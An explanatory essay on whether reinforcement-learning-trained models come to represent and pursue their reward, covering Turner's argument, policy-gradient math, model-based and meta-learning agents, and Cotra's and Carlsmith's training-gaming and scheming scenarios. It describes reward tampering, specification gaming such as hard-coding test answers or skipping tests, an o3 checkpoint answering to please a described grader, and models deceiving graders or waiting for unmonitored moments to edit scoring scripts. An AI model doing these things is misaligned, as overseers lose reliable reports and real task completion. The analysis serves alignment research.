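# Do Trained Models Come to Represent and Pursue Their Reward?

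## What it means for a model to represent and pursue its reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, some process gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a language model learns programming this way. In each task, it reads a bug report and edits the code, and its reward is 1 if all the tests then pass and 0 if any fail. After many tasks, it passes far more tests than it did at the start.

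That result leaves open what has changed inside the model. It may only have become better at fixing bugs, or it may also have come to carry information about the tests that score it, and fix bugs because the tests reward doing so. On most tasks, nobody could tell which by reading the model's code. The difference would matter on a task with poor tests, because a model that aims to pass tests has no reason to do more than they check.

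### How the reward enters training

The coding model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Researchers also call it a policy, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions. Here the situation is the text the model is given (the bug report, the code, the output of any commands it has run), and the action is the text it writes next. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

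The grader is whatever scores the attempt. For the coding model, it is a test suite, an ordinary program that does not learn. Many tasks have no such program. For example, no test can check whether an explanation of a bug is clear. For these tasks, developers often use a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model's output as a single number for the probability that people would prefer the answer. A person or another language model can also grade the attempt.

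Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes the training loop. The model acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function scores its actions, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely in the next batch and low-scoring ones less likely. In policy-gradient methods, which include the usual algorithms for language models, the update reinforces each action in proportion to the reward that followed it.

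In ordinary training of this kind, the reward number is used to update the weights but is never given to the model as an input. The test suite produces its 1 or 0 after the episode ends, and the model starts the next episode with no memory of the last. Ringer compares the process to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. Engineers could include the reward in the model's input, as a commenter on the post points out, but they usually don't.

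The algorithm can improve a model that has no information about its reward, but a model may still have some. The coding model may be able to run some of the tests and read the failures. Before reinforcement learning begins, it has also usually learned from a large body of text that includes descriptions of graders, test suites and reinforcement learning itself.

### From earning reward to tampering with it

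A model "going for reward" can mean at least five different things. The least demanding is that it earns a lot of reward, which only requires that its actions score well, whatever produces them. Alexander Meinke's *Physics of RL* is a mathematical toy model of how training might favour reasoning about reward. Its limiting case is a policy that has memorised a look-up table of good actions for every training environment. A coding model of this sort would store the right patch for every bug it had met, and would score perfectly without representing tests or how well it was doing.

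A model can also earn high reward without the intended solution. The coding model could write a function that recognises the exact inputs in the tests and returns the expected answers without computing them. This is specification gaming, which means earning reward through an unintended solution while leaving the reward mechanism intact. Even a very simple agent can do it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. They do not count this as reward-seeking because the agent had no awareness of its situation.

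A model may, further, carry a value estimate, an internal signal of how much reward or success to expect from the present state. Slides by de Font Reaulx on reinforcement learning and motivation present such an estimate, the value function, as what an agent typically uses to know what to do at any given moment. One standard way to learn it is temporal-difference learning. Write V(s) for the estimate before a step, r for the reward the step brings and V(s′) for the estimate after it. The error is

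δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

and the algorithm shifts the old estimate by that error. Suppose the coding model has a signal that rises when it locates the faulty line and falls when an edit breaks another function, and suppose it backtracks when the signal drops. Nothing in the signal need concern the source of the reward. It could track the condition of the code alone, and take the same value whether a test suite, a person or nobody at all was going to score the result.

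A model represents something, in the sense used here, if its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) carry information about that thing and the model uses the information in choosing what to do. The coding model represents its grader if, for example, its activations encode that a test suite will run and never try an empty file, and this makes some difference to what it writes. The difference need not raise the score. The model might handle empty files anyway and warn the user that the tests miss them. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes. A model can reason about its overseers at length and then ignore what they reward or act against it.

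A model is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it believes the grader rewards them. A reward-seeking version of our coding model leaves out the handling of empty files because it believes the tests never cover them, and would include it if it believed they did. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report a real case in the companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained an apparently stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

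Reward tampering means altering the mechanism that computes, stores or reports the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) contrasts it with "reward gaming", which exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing it. The paper lists four things a model could tamper with: the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the reward model scores, the code that implements it, and the place in memory that holds the result.

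*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the contrast more exact by writing the reward at time t as R(S_t; Θ), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ is a set of parameters that determines which reward function is in force. The designers intend the setting Θ*, and the machine runs Θ_t. The designers hope the two will match, provided that certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. An agent that makes those conditions fail tampers with the reward function. An agent can also leave Θ_t unchanged and tamper with the input by corrupting the information about S_t that the function receives, which the paper treats as a separate problem. For example, a coding model tampers with the function if it rewrites the scoring script to always return 1, and with the input if it forges a test report for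 the unaltered script to read.

Whether an action counts as tampering with the reward depends on how engineers have built the system. Deleting a failing test is tampering if the deleted file determines the reward, but it doesn't affect the reward if the trainers run their own copy. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, likewise distinguish the reward number in the log files from the one the training algorithm uses. A model that edited only the log would not change the weight update.

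Tampering can occur without anything that resembles a motive, so the five do not form a strict hierarchy. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that has learned to mark every difficult test it meets with "skip", which tells a Python testing tool to pass over the test. The model can do this without ever reasoning about reward. If those tests determine the reward, this habit interferes with the grader even though nothing in the model represents a grader.

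### Two definitions of pursuing reward

Much of the disagreement over whether trained models pursue reward comes from definitions that classify such cases differently. Alex Turner, a critic of the assumption that trained models aim at their reward, defines a "reward optimizer" as a model that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. If the coding model were a reward optimizer, it would leave the bug in place and have the scoring script record a 1 rather than fix the bug and have the script record a 0. The definition doesn't depend on how the model arrives at this choice, and Turner explicitly allows that a reward optimizer may contain no representation of reward and may not search for it.

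Højmark and colleagues define a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process, and its beliefs about that process guide its behavior. They use "grader" broadly, for a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. In their account, reward-seeking varies in degree and across settings. The same model might follow habit in ordinary conversation and reason about graders in coding tasks that look like its training.

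If the habit of skipping difficult tests were general enough that a model always chose a recorded 1 over a fixed bug, the model would meet Turner's definition but not Højmark and colleagues'. A model that writes careful code because it believes careful code scores well, but that would refuse to abandon a bug to get a recorded 1, is reward-seeking to some degree but not a reward optimizer. Evidence that models adjust their work to what they believe graders want therefore does not refute the claim that they will not become reward optimizers. Similarly, evidence that models rarely tamper does not show that they ignore their graders.

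A model might seek reward or the grader's approval as an end in itself, which makes it a terminal reward-seeker, or as a means to something else, which makes it an instrumental one. A coding model might try to pass its tests because passing is what it ultimately cares about, or because failing would lead the trainers to change it and it wants to keep its present goals. Both kinds produce the same code when a grader is present, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate them. Without a grader, the two should behave differently. The instrumental seeker has no further reason to satisfy a process that can no longer affect what it cares about, while the terminal seeker's goal no longer favours any particular behaviour.

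Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the terminal category more narrowly, as models that intrinsically value doing well in the reward process on the current episode. This excludes a model that wants to maximise its reward over all time. If such a model played along in training to gain power later for that purpose, Carlsmith would class it as a schemer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also starts from a "classic" reward-seeker that cares about the current episode, and warns that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. "Reward" can also mean several things. Meinke leaves open whether a model would think of it as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location.

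In the discussion of Meinke's toy model, a commenter objected that its central contrast, between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process and optimising for that, ran two distinctions together. One concerns whether the system plans ahead. The other concerns whether it treats the reward process as part of the world, open to change like anything else, or acts as if that process were fixed. The commenter's example was a fitness agent whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. An agent that plans but takes the formula as given might force the user into endless exercise, whereas one that counts the formula among the things it can change might set its own reward to infinity. For the coding model the four combinations look like this:

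| | Acts as if the scoring were fixed | Treats the scoring as something it can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Studies the tests, then designs code that passes them and hides its defects from reviewers | Works out how to gain write access to the scoring script, and waits for an unmonitored moment to edit it |
| **Does not plan ahead** | Happens to return one expected answer directly, and training strengthens this into a habit | Happens to skip one difficult test, and training strengthens this into a habit |

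Under the commenter's division, a model can interfere with the reward process without having a plan, since training can build up that behavior from accidents. A model can also plan carefully around its grader without ever thinking of changing it. Reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense depends on the model's beliefs about the grader, so a model can be reward-seeking whether or not it is willing to alter the grader.

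### What probes, steering and behavioural tests can show

Researchers who suspect that the coding model represents its test suite might begin with a linear probe. They record the model's activations on prompts where tests will score the work and on prompts where no tests will, then fit a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

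A probe's success does not show that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, gives several reasons for caution. The probe may have found something that accompanies the concept, such as the word "assert" in the prompt. Later layers may never use the information. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise, so careful studies train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on them. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the concept may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

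Experiments on concepts other than reward show that the features most closely aligned with a probe can be a poor, though not worthless, guide to what drives a model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations down into thousands of component features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers and removing 54 flipped 27%, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random features. The difference was smaller when they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with shared features flipping 12% of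 answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a representation. Researchers add a direction to the activations, or remove it, and see whether behaviour changes. If strengthening the supposed "tests will run" direction made the coding model cater to the tests more, that would be evidence that the direction influences its choices. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared probing with steering in six language models from the Pythia family, each at eight points in training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every model size, from the earliest point onward. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, and it made answers worse in four of the others. Xun tried only the simplest kind of push, at a single place in the network, so the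 null results do not prove that the models ignored the variable.

Removal has a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues explain that behaviour may survive removal because the network stores the same information elsewhere. Positive results also need careful interpretation, since steering along one direction can disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another. Steering can show that something in the activations affects behaviour, but it does not by itself reveal the mechanism, let alone whether the model values reward for its own sake.

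Behavioural tests measure how a model acts when circumstances change, without examining its internals. They can show that a belief about the grader affects the model's behaviour, which internal methods can only suggest, but they need situations where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If a coding task's tests reward a proper fix, a model that aims to help the user and a model that aims to pass the tests write the same code. When the prompt stages a conflict, a capable model may recognise the set-up. Højmark and colleagues report a model that sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so. To avoid this problem, they change the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, and keep the grader's preferences out of the prompt.

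## Why being trained on reward does not by itself make a model value reward

Turner's widely cited *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake and above other things. The claim allows for models that care about reward a little, or that use it as a means. It contradicts how many readers interpret a standard textbook, which introduces reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". They take this to describe the trained model's goal.

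### From a reward button to values about trash

Turner's example is a robot that learns to tidy up. Whenever the robot puts trash in a can, a person presses a button that sends a number, the reward, to the training algorithm, which then changes the robot's weights. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests a treat that the robot enjoys and could learn to want.

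The update makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. On Turner's account, it does so by strengthening the computations that led to the action. For example, one part of the network might detect trash near the centre of the camera image, and another part might close the gripper in response. A button press after a successful pick-up strengthens the link between these two parts.

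Turner then assumes that early in training none of these computations concern reward. The robot could put trash away because it expects a button press to follow, but Turner sees no more reason to expect this than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to put trash away for the sake of blue walls. If the robot never acts on thoughts about the button, no update can strengthen them.

The robot's values therefore form around trash and whatever else accompanied its early successes. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press more often in future, but none of its values favour that outcome. If it plans well, it has a reason not to press, since a robot that cared mainly about button presses would stop putting trash away.

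Turner does describe a way an agent could come to value reward. Someone eating pizza might be thinking about friends and the way to the shop, or about how rewarding the pizza will be. Any thoughts about reward get strengthened along with the others, so a person who often had them would act for the sake of reward more often. Turner expected trained agents to pick up some values of this kind, but weaker ones that form only after the agent cares about other things.

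### The expected effect of one update

The mathematics of policy gradients shows how much an update depends on what the model already does. REINFORCE, the simplest method in the family, changes the weights in the direction

∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here J is the expected reward, τ is one episode, R(τ) is the reward it earned, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t. E is the average over episodes that the policy generates. Each term ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that would make one of the actions more likely. The reward only determines how far the weights move in that direction or, if the reward is negative, in the opposite direction.

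To see the effect on a single action, take a policy that makes one choice in one situation. It stores a number z, called a logit, for each action and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

If the policy takes action b and earns r(b), REINFORCE changes the logit of action a in proportion to

r(b) · (1[a = b] − π(a)),

where 1[a = b] equals 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. Now average over the actions the policy might take. The first part counts only when the policy takes a, which happens with probability π(a), so it contributes π(a) r(a). The second part contributes −π(a) times the mean reward r̄. With a learning rate η, the result is

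expected change in z_a = η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* for the single-situation case. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) contains a short proof for policies that face many situations. In that version of the formula, the advantage replaces r(a) − r̄. The advantage is how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same situation.

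Because of the factor π(a), an action that the policy almost never takes hardly moves, even if its reward is large. Suppose a model can do its task, idle, or press its own reward button:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Expected push on its logit (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Idle | 0.499999 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Press the reward button | 0.000001 | 10 | +0.0000095 |

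The mean reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.000001 × 10 = 0.50001. The push towards the task is 0.5 × (1 − 0.50001), or about 0.25, and the push towards the button is 0.000001 × (10 − 0.50001), or about 0.0000095. Training pushes the model towards the task about 26,000 times as hard as towards the button, even though pressing the button gives ten times as much reward.

The probability of a button press even falls for a while, because the button's logit barely changes as the task's logit rises. By the time the model does the task 99% of the time, that probability is about a fifth of its starting value.

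If training followed the exact average update, the model would eventually learn to press the button. Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with exact updates converges on the best action, and that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. But their bound also contains the factor 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action reaches during training, so convergence can be extremely slow when that action is rare. In the example, with a learning rate of 1, pressing the button becomes the dominant action after roughly half a billion updates. Convergence can be even slower when a policy must act well in many situations. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems in which softmax policy gradient needs at least exponential time to get within a fixed distance of the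 best policy.

Real training only estimates the average from the episodes the model happens to generate. If the chance of a button press is one in a million per episode, 100,000 episodes have less than a 10% chance of including one. If none does, the reward of 10 never enters an update. This is why Turner gives little weight to theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy. Turner says that such a guarantee, taken at face value, would mean that a learning algorithm could force a person to cross the world for a very rewarding drug. But people who never try the drug never receive the update from its reward, and a learner that did try everything at least once would soon kill itself.

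### What changes once the model presses the button

An accidental press can still produce a large update, because the factor π(a) reflects how rarely the action occurs and does not shrink the update when it does. If the algorithm subtracts the mean reward of 0.5 before each update, as is common, one press raises the button's logit by about 9.5η, whereas one completed task raises the task's logit by 0.25η.

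How much this matters depends on the learning rate, η. At η = 0.1, one press raises the probability of pressing the button from one in a million to about four in a million, and the model may never press it again. At η = 1, one press raises that probability to about 60%.

The button's rarity adds to the effect of its larger reward. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, shows that, for a given advantage, the total size of the change in the logits is proportional to

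√(1 − 2P + C),

where P is the probability of the chosen action and C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all actions. In the example, C is about 0.5. The square root comes to about 0.71 for the task and 1.22 for the button, so a press would move the logits 1.7 times as far as a completed task even if both had the same advantage.

Many current language models learn through methods that compare attempts with one another. GRPO, for example, has the model answer the same prompt several times, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of sixteen attempts with one button press, eight completed tasks and seven cases of idling, the mean reward is 18/16, or 1.125. Doing the task scores slightly below average, so the update lowers the task's logit a little. But it lowers the logit for idling about eight times as much, so while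 button presses are still rare, a small update still makes the task more likely.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, find two stages in how language models learn from problems with checkable answers. At first, training shifts probability among answers the model already gives often, and the probability of a better but rare answer hardly changes. Later, when the familiar good answer is close to certain, its probability grows more slowly. If the model then occasionally samples the better answer, training raises that answer's probability and lowers the familiar one's. A model that has ignored its reward button for most of training could therefore still start pressing it near the end.

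A policy that ended up pressing the button almost every time would be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, even though the policy in this example consists of three numbers and represents nothing. In 2022, Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the model can foresee what pressing it would do. After that, Turner expected the model's other values to stop it from pressing the button, which would protect the model by keeping π(button) close to zero in the formula.

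The three-action policy has a separate logit for each action, so an update changes an untried action's logit only through the softmax. In a neural network such as a language model, the same weights contribute to many actions, so training on one action can make a similar but untried one more likely. For example, a coding model that has learned to skip difficult tests might be more willing to edit a scoring script the first time it sees one, and the formula alone cannot rule this out.

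### How the premises fare for language models

In ordinary policy-gradient training, reward acts on the model's weights. This premise is less informative when developers also put rewards, or evidence about them, into the model's input, because the model can then respond to what it reads about reward as well as through changes to its weights.

An update does not necessarily strengthen the computations behind an action. Turner's essay at first described reward in policy-gradient training as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner corrected this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward gives more weight to certain actions in certain situations. The policy-gradient formula supports only the corrected version, because it gives the change in an action's probability, which many different changes inside a network could produce.

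Turner suspects that training most easily extends concepts the network already has. For example, a person who already runs from wolves may, after a frightening encounter with a bear, learn to run from large furry animals in general. Geodesic is a research group that studies the state of models just before reinforcement learning. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrate how what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries at the start, since strategies that begin with an advantage tend to pull further ahead. Two models could therefore earn the same reward through different reasoning because they began with different reasoning habits.

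In 2025, Turner withdrew the premise that early computations are not about reward, at least for language models, and called it a mistake in the original argument. In the 2022 essay, Turner had imagined a robot that starts with no knowledge of training and learns about trash long before it learns about buttons. Turner also noted there, without analysing how, that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations. People come to value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system, but language models are trained on text about reward and reward optimisation before reinforcement learning begins.

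In the three-action example, dropping this premise means changing a probability. Suppose that pretraining makes the model consider the button often enough to press it 1% of the time, and that the model still does the task 50% of the time. The mean reward rises to 0.6. The expected push towards the button is then 0.01 × 9.4, or 0.094, which is almost half the push of 0.2 towards the task, so the argument that an unexplored action receives almost no reinforcement no longer applies.

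A model that knows enough about reward models to write an essay on them may still never think about them while fixing a bug. Training can strengthen reasoning about reward only if that reasoning occurs during attempts that then score well. The o3 checkpoint that chose an even number to please a grader did reason this way, but it came from late in training, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurred at the start.

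Even if all of Turner's premises are true, the update rule alone does not establish the conclusion that values form around things other than reward. In the trash example, every early success involves both trash in a can and a button press. A learner could come to value either or both, and the update rule doesn't determine which. Turner responds to the idea that training selects for reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash being put away. Training could still favour reasoning about reward if that reasoning led to more reward across many tasks, as *Physics of RL* proposes.

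The claim that a model with other values would refuse to press the button depends on the model being able to plan and having fairly stable values. Such a model also might not leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that the model would probably want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the model's values in ways the model wouldn't endorse. Pope counts this as seeking power, not reward.

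### What Turner now expects

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. One reason is that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce reasoning that uses it. Another is that they have been trained on many stories in which clever AI systems try to get reward, and a model that comes to regard itself as a clever AI might act out that stereotype.

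Turner's remaining reason is that language models are easier to direct than expected. A developer who wanted a reward optimizer could tell a model to prioritise reward. To make the tendency last, Turner suggests generating attempts with an instruction to maximise reward, then training the model on those attempts with the instruction removed from the prompts. This makes reward optimizers easier to build on purpose, but it has little bearing on whether ordinary training produces them by accident.

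Turner still holds that the reward signal is not by definition what a trained model tries to obtain, and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. Both claims are about what reward is, and the update formula supports them because it does not require the policy to contain any goal.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a model whose main aim is its reward signal, and has published conditions under which an experiment would count against this. The prediction has less theoretical support than it had in 2022, because the withdrawn premise made it seem unlikely that a model would think about reward early in training. Turner accepts that evidence has to settle the question. In Turner's view, coding models that hard-code the answers to tests do not count against the prediction, because they game the task's specification, while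 the 2022 argument was about models whose aim is the reward signal itself.

### Agents that predict reward by design

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. Model-free algorithms do not build a separate model of the environment for planning. Some other systems do, and the assumption that early computations have nothing to do with reward is false for them from the start.

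MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari games, clearly represents expected reward in the full sense. It learns to predict the immediate reward of a step, the longer-term value of a position and the moves worth considering. It then searches through possible futures and favours moves that lead to high predicted returns. Its programmers designed it to predict reward and to use those predictions to choose moves, so neither ability had to emerge on its own during training.

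Turner still didn't expect this kind of search to produce a reward optimizer. Turner named one exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment to maximise its reward and that nobody could build in full. Turner guessed that the deciding factor is how much of a system's computation is search when it chooses an action.

Steve Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* examines what future AI systems would want if they worked somewhat like the human brain, with a learned model of the world, a learned prediction of reward, and a planner that picks actions with high predicted reward. Such an agent cannot use the true reward function to evaluate imagined situations. It can only learn from rewards it has actually received, so its planner pursues whatever has come to have a high predicted reward.

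Byrnes describes the system as an agent with desires plus a simple process that edits them. When the agent gets more reward than it predicted, this process makes whatever the agent was thinking about at the time more desirable. The agent might be thinking about the reward signal itself, and so come to want it. But the process also makes food, friends and other things more desirable. Byrnes therefore concludes that a planning agent generally does not aim to maximise the reward signal, even though the system as a whole is built to predict and raise reward.

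One of Byrnes's reasons follows from the temporal-difference error, δ = r + V(s′) − V(s). Suppose a child gets a reward of 5 from eating candy. At first the child predicts no reward, so δ = 5 and the idea of eating candy becomes attractive. With experience, the child comes to predict 5. If the child expects no further reward afterwards, V(s′) = 0 and δ = 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. Years later, the child learns that candy is rewarding because it triggers certain signals in the brain. This explanation is true and just as good, but the idea of eating candy already predicts the reward, so no error remains to make the signals themselves attractive.

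If credit goes mainly to events just before the unexpected reward, a model is also less likely to come to value the reward signal itself, because the signal arrives after those events. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, where an agent prefers more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. Byrnes expects the weak form in most people, and probably in brain-like AI systems if a drive for reward appears at all.

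This protection lasts only while the old predictions remain accurate. A drug that directly triggers the brain's reward signals produces a large, unpredicted reward, and learning then makes the drug attractive. Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* applies this to an AI whose reward function is wired to a physical button on a wall, and argues that the AI will generally come to want people to press the button, much as an animal that has had a few doses of an addictive drug wants more. Byrnes's earlier article said only that a robot with a remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote.

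Wanting the button pressed differs from wanting the reward signal. An agent that wants the button pressed has no reason to open the wall and short the wire behind it unless it has learned to expect reward from doing so. If it tried this and received reward, its predictions would change and it might want to do it again. A planning agent can therefore come to interfere with the reward mechanism through a series of unexpected rewards, even if it did not want to at first.

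### Agents that learn from the rewards they see

The writer and independent researcher Gwern argues that Turner's conclusion doesn't hold even for model-free methods, to which Turner restricts it. Through meta-learning, a simple training algorithm can produce a network that itself runs a more sophisticated learning algorithm, and this inner algorithm may optimise reward.

Gwern gives the example of a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives reward. A simple network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to always pull left. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left. It learned a habit that happened to produce reward, as one would expect from Turner's argument.

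A network with memory can be given its past rewards as input and trained while the rewarded lever changes from time to time. After training, the experimenter freezes the network's weights and switches the rewarded lever again. The network pulls the old lever perhaps five times, receives nothing, and moves to the other one. It can do this without any change to its weights because it learned during training to treat a run of failures as evidence of a switch, and to choose whichever lever now seems likely to give a reward.

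In 2016, Duan and colleagues (*RL²*) and Wang and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) trained networks of this kind. At each step, the network received the current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. Its memory carried over between attempts at the same task. The tasks included sets of slot machines with payout odds that differed between sets, so no fixed choice could do well on all of them. With frozen weights, the trained networks explored new machines and settled on those that paid better. Wang and colleagues also found that a network trained by a model-free algorithm behaved like a planner in a two-step choice task.

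These networks use information about reward to choose their actions, so a model-free training algorithm can produce a policy that responds to reward itself. But Turner's definition requires a choice between reward and the task, and the lever task cannot show whether the network values reward over the task because getting reward is the task. Gwern also points out that a developer could replace the trained network with one line of code that repeats the last action while recent rewards are high and otherwise switches. That rule would follow the reward just as closely without planning or wanting anything.

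The inner algorithm may also pursue something other than what the outer one rewards. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems in which a slow outer process, such as natural selection, trains a faster inner one that may be misguided. For example, evolution produced people who plan to win at Go, though natural selection doesn't reward winning at Go. Meta-learning therefore refutes the inference that a model-free algorithm cannot produce a reward-optimising policy, but it doesn't show that such algorithms usually produce one.

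The idea matters for language models because their input already contains a record of what has happened so far. A user can paste in ten earlier attempts at a slogan with a score beside each, and the model can write an eleventh that borrows from the best. This is in-context reinforcement learning, which happens without changing the model's weights. Developers can also train for it directly by rewarding a model for improving over a series of attempts. Gwern's directory of meta-learning papers lists one example, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang et al., 2025).

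A coding model often sees something close to its reward, even when the reward number is not in its input. It edits a file, runs the tests it has access to, reads the failures and tries again. Over many tasks with different requirements, training rewards it for using those results well. The model could learn a general procedure of finding whatever in the input shows how well the attempt is going and changing the work until that indicator improves. If the visible tests differ from the hidden ones that set the reward, a model following this procedure would try to pass the visible tests.

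A capable model will almost unavoidably do some learning while it runs. In the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, one commenter argued that any intelligent policy must be able to do this, so it is unsurprising that reinforcement learning produces one that does. The commenter also saw almost no evidence in the paper under discussion that the network had learned to search through possible actions. A model can adapt quickly to feedback without searching for whatever earns the most reward.

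### Training can optimise reward without the policy doing so

Distinguishing optimisation by the training process from optimisation by the trained policy resolves some of the disagreement. Turner recalls challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after a talk in which Bengio presented reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximise reward. A reader of Turner's essay suggested that both could be right. Training searches for the highest-reward policy it can find, but that policy need not pursue reward when it runs. In the three-action example, each expected update moves the logits in the direction that raises mean reward, while the finished policy only samples an action from its probabilities.

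Turner replied that Bengio had made a claim about trained policies, namely that by default they maximise reward even in situations unlike their training. That claim does not follow from the fact that training raised the reward on past episodes. A trash-collecting robot in a new building might look for trash, for the person with the reward button, or for neither.

The system around a model can also optimise reward when the model does not. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model may have no representation of the reward model, and would write the same answers if the system picked one at random.

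Researchers also select among training methods, keeping those that produce high-scoring policies and abandoning the rest. Turner considered whether this could eventually produce policies that care about reward and judged the pressure probably too weak. The selection is based on scores, and a policy that simply does the task well can score as highly as one that does it for the sake of the score.

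## Why training may still select for reasoning about reward

Turner's trash-collecting robot learns one job, but developers train language models on many kinds of task at once. This variety is the basis of an argument that training will strengthen reasoning about reward even if the model rarely does it at first.

Suppose the coding model has picked up two habits. When it edits code that handles dates, it checks leap years, because tests for such code often include 29 February. On tasks of any kind, it also sometimes guesses what the hidden tests cover and writes code to pass them. The leap-year habit earns extra reward only on date tasks, so only those tasks strengthen it. Guessing what the tests cover can earn extra reward on dates, currency conversion and file permissions, so all of these tasks can strengthen that habit, and it still works on kinds of task the model has not seen in training.

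### Models that play the training game

*Without specific countermeasures* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) develops this argument through the story of Alex, an imaginary model that a company trains to do scientific research. The company trains Alex on a wide range of hard tasks and bases much of Alex's reward on human judgements. Alex becomes a good general planner and acquires what Cotra calls situational awareness, which includes knowing that it is a machine-learning model and understanding how its designers train it and how they think.

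Human graders make systematic mistakes, so Alex would sometimes get more reward by telling them what they want to hear, or by making its work look better than it is, than by being honest. If Alex can predict those mistakes, it can get extra reward wherever they occur. Cotra concludes that training will push Alex to "play the training game", appearing safe and helpful at all times while deceiving its graders when that increases its reward.

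The story assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions. Cotra reasons that training then pushes Alex to maximise expected reward, and so to act on what it knows about its graders. This step needs more support, even on the story's assumptions. As the three-action example showed, an update does little for behaviour that the model almost never tries, so for training to have this effect, Alex's knowledge of its graders must already shape some of its attempts. Cotra leaves open whether Alex would seek reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

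Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* is mainly about that difference in motive. Carlsmith uses "training-gamer" for any model that understands its training process and optimises for reward on the episode, whatever its reasons. A schemer does so to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith is concerned mainly because a very wide range of long-term goals would give a model a reason to score well, whereas a goal that leads to high scores without training-gaming has to be much more specific.

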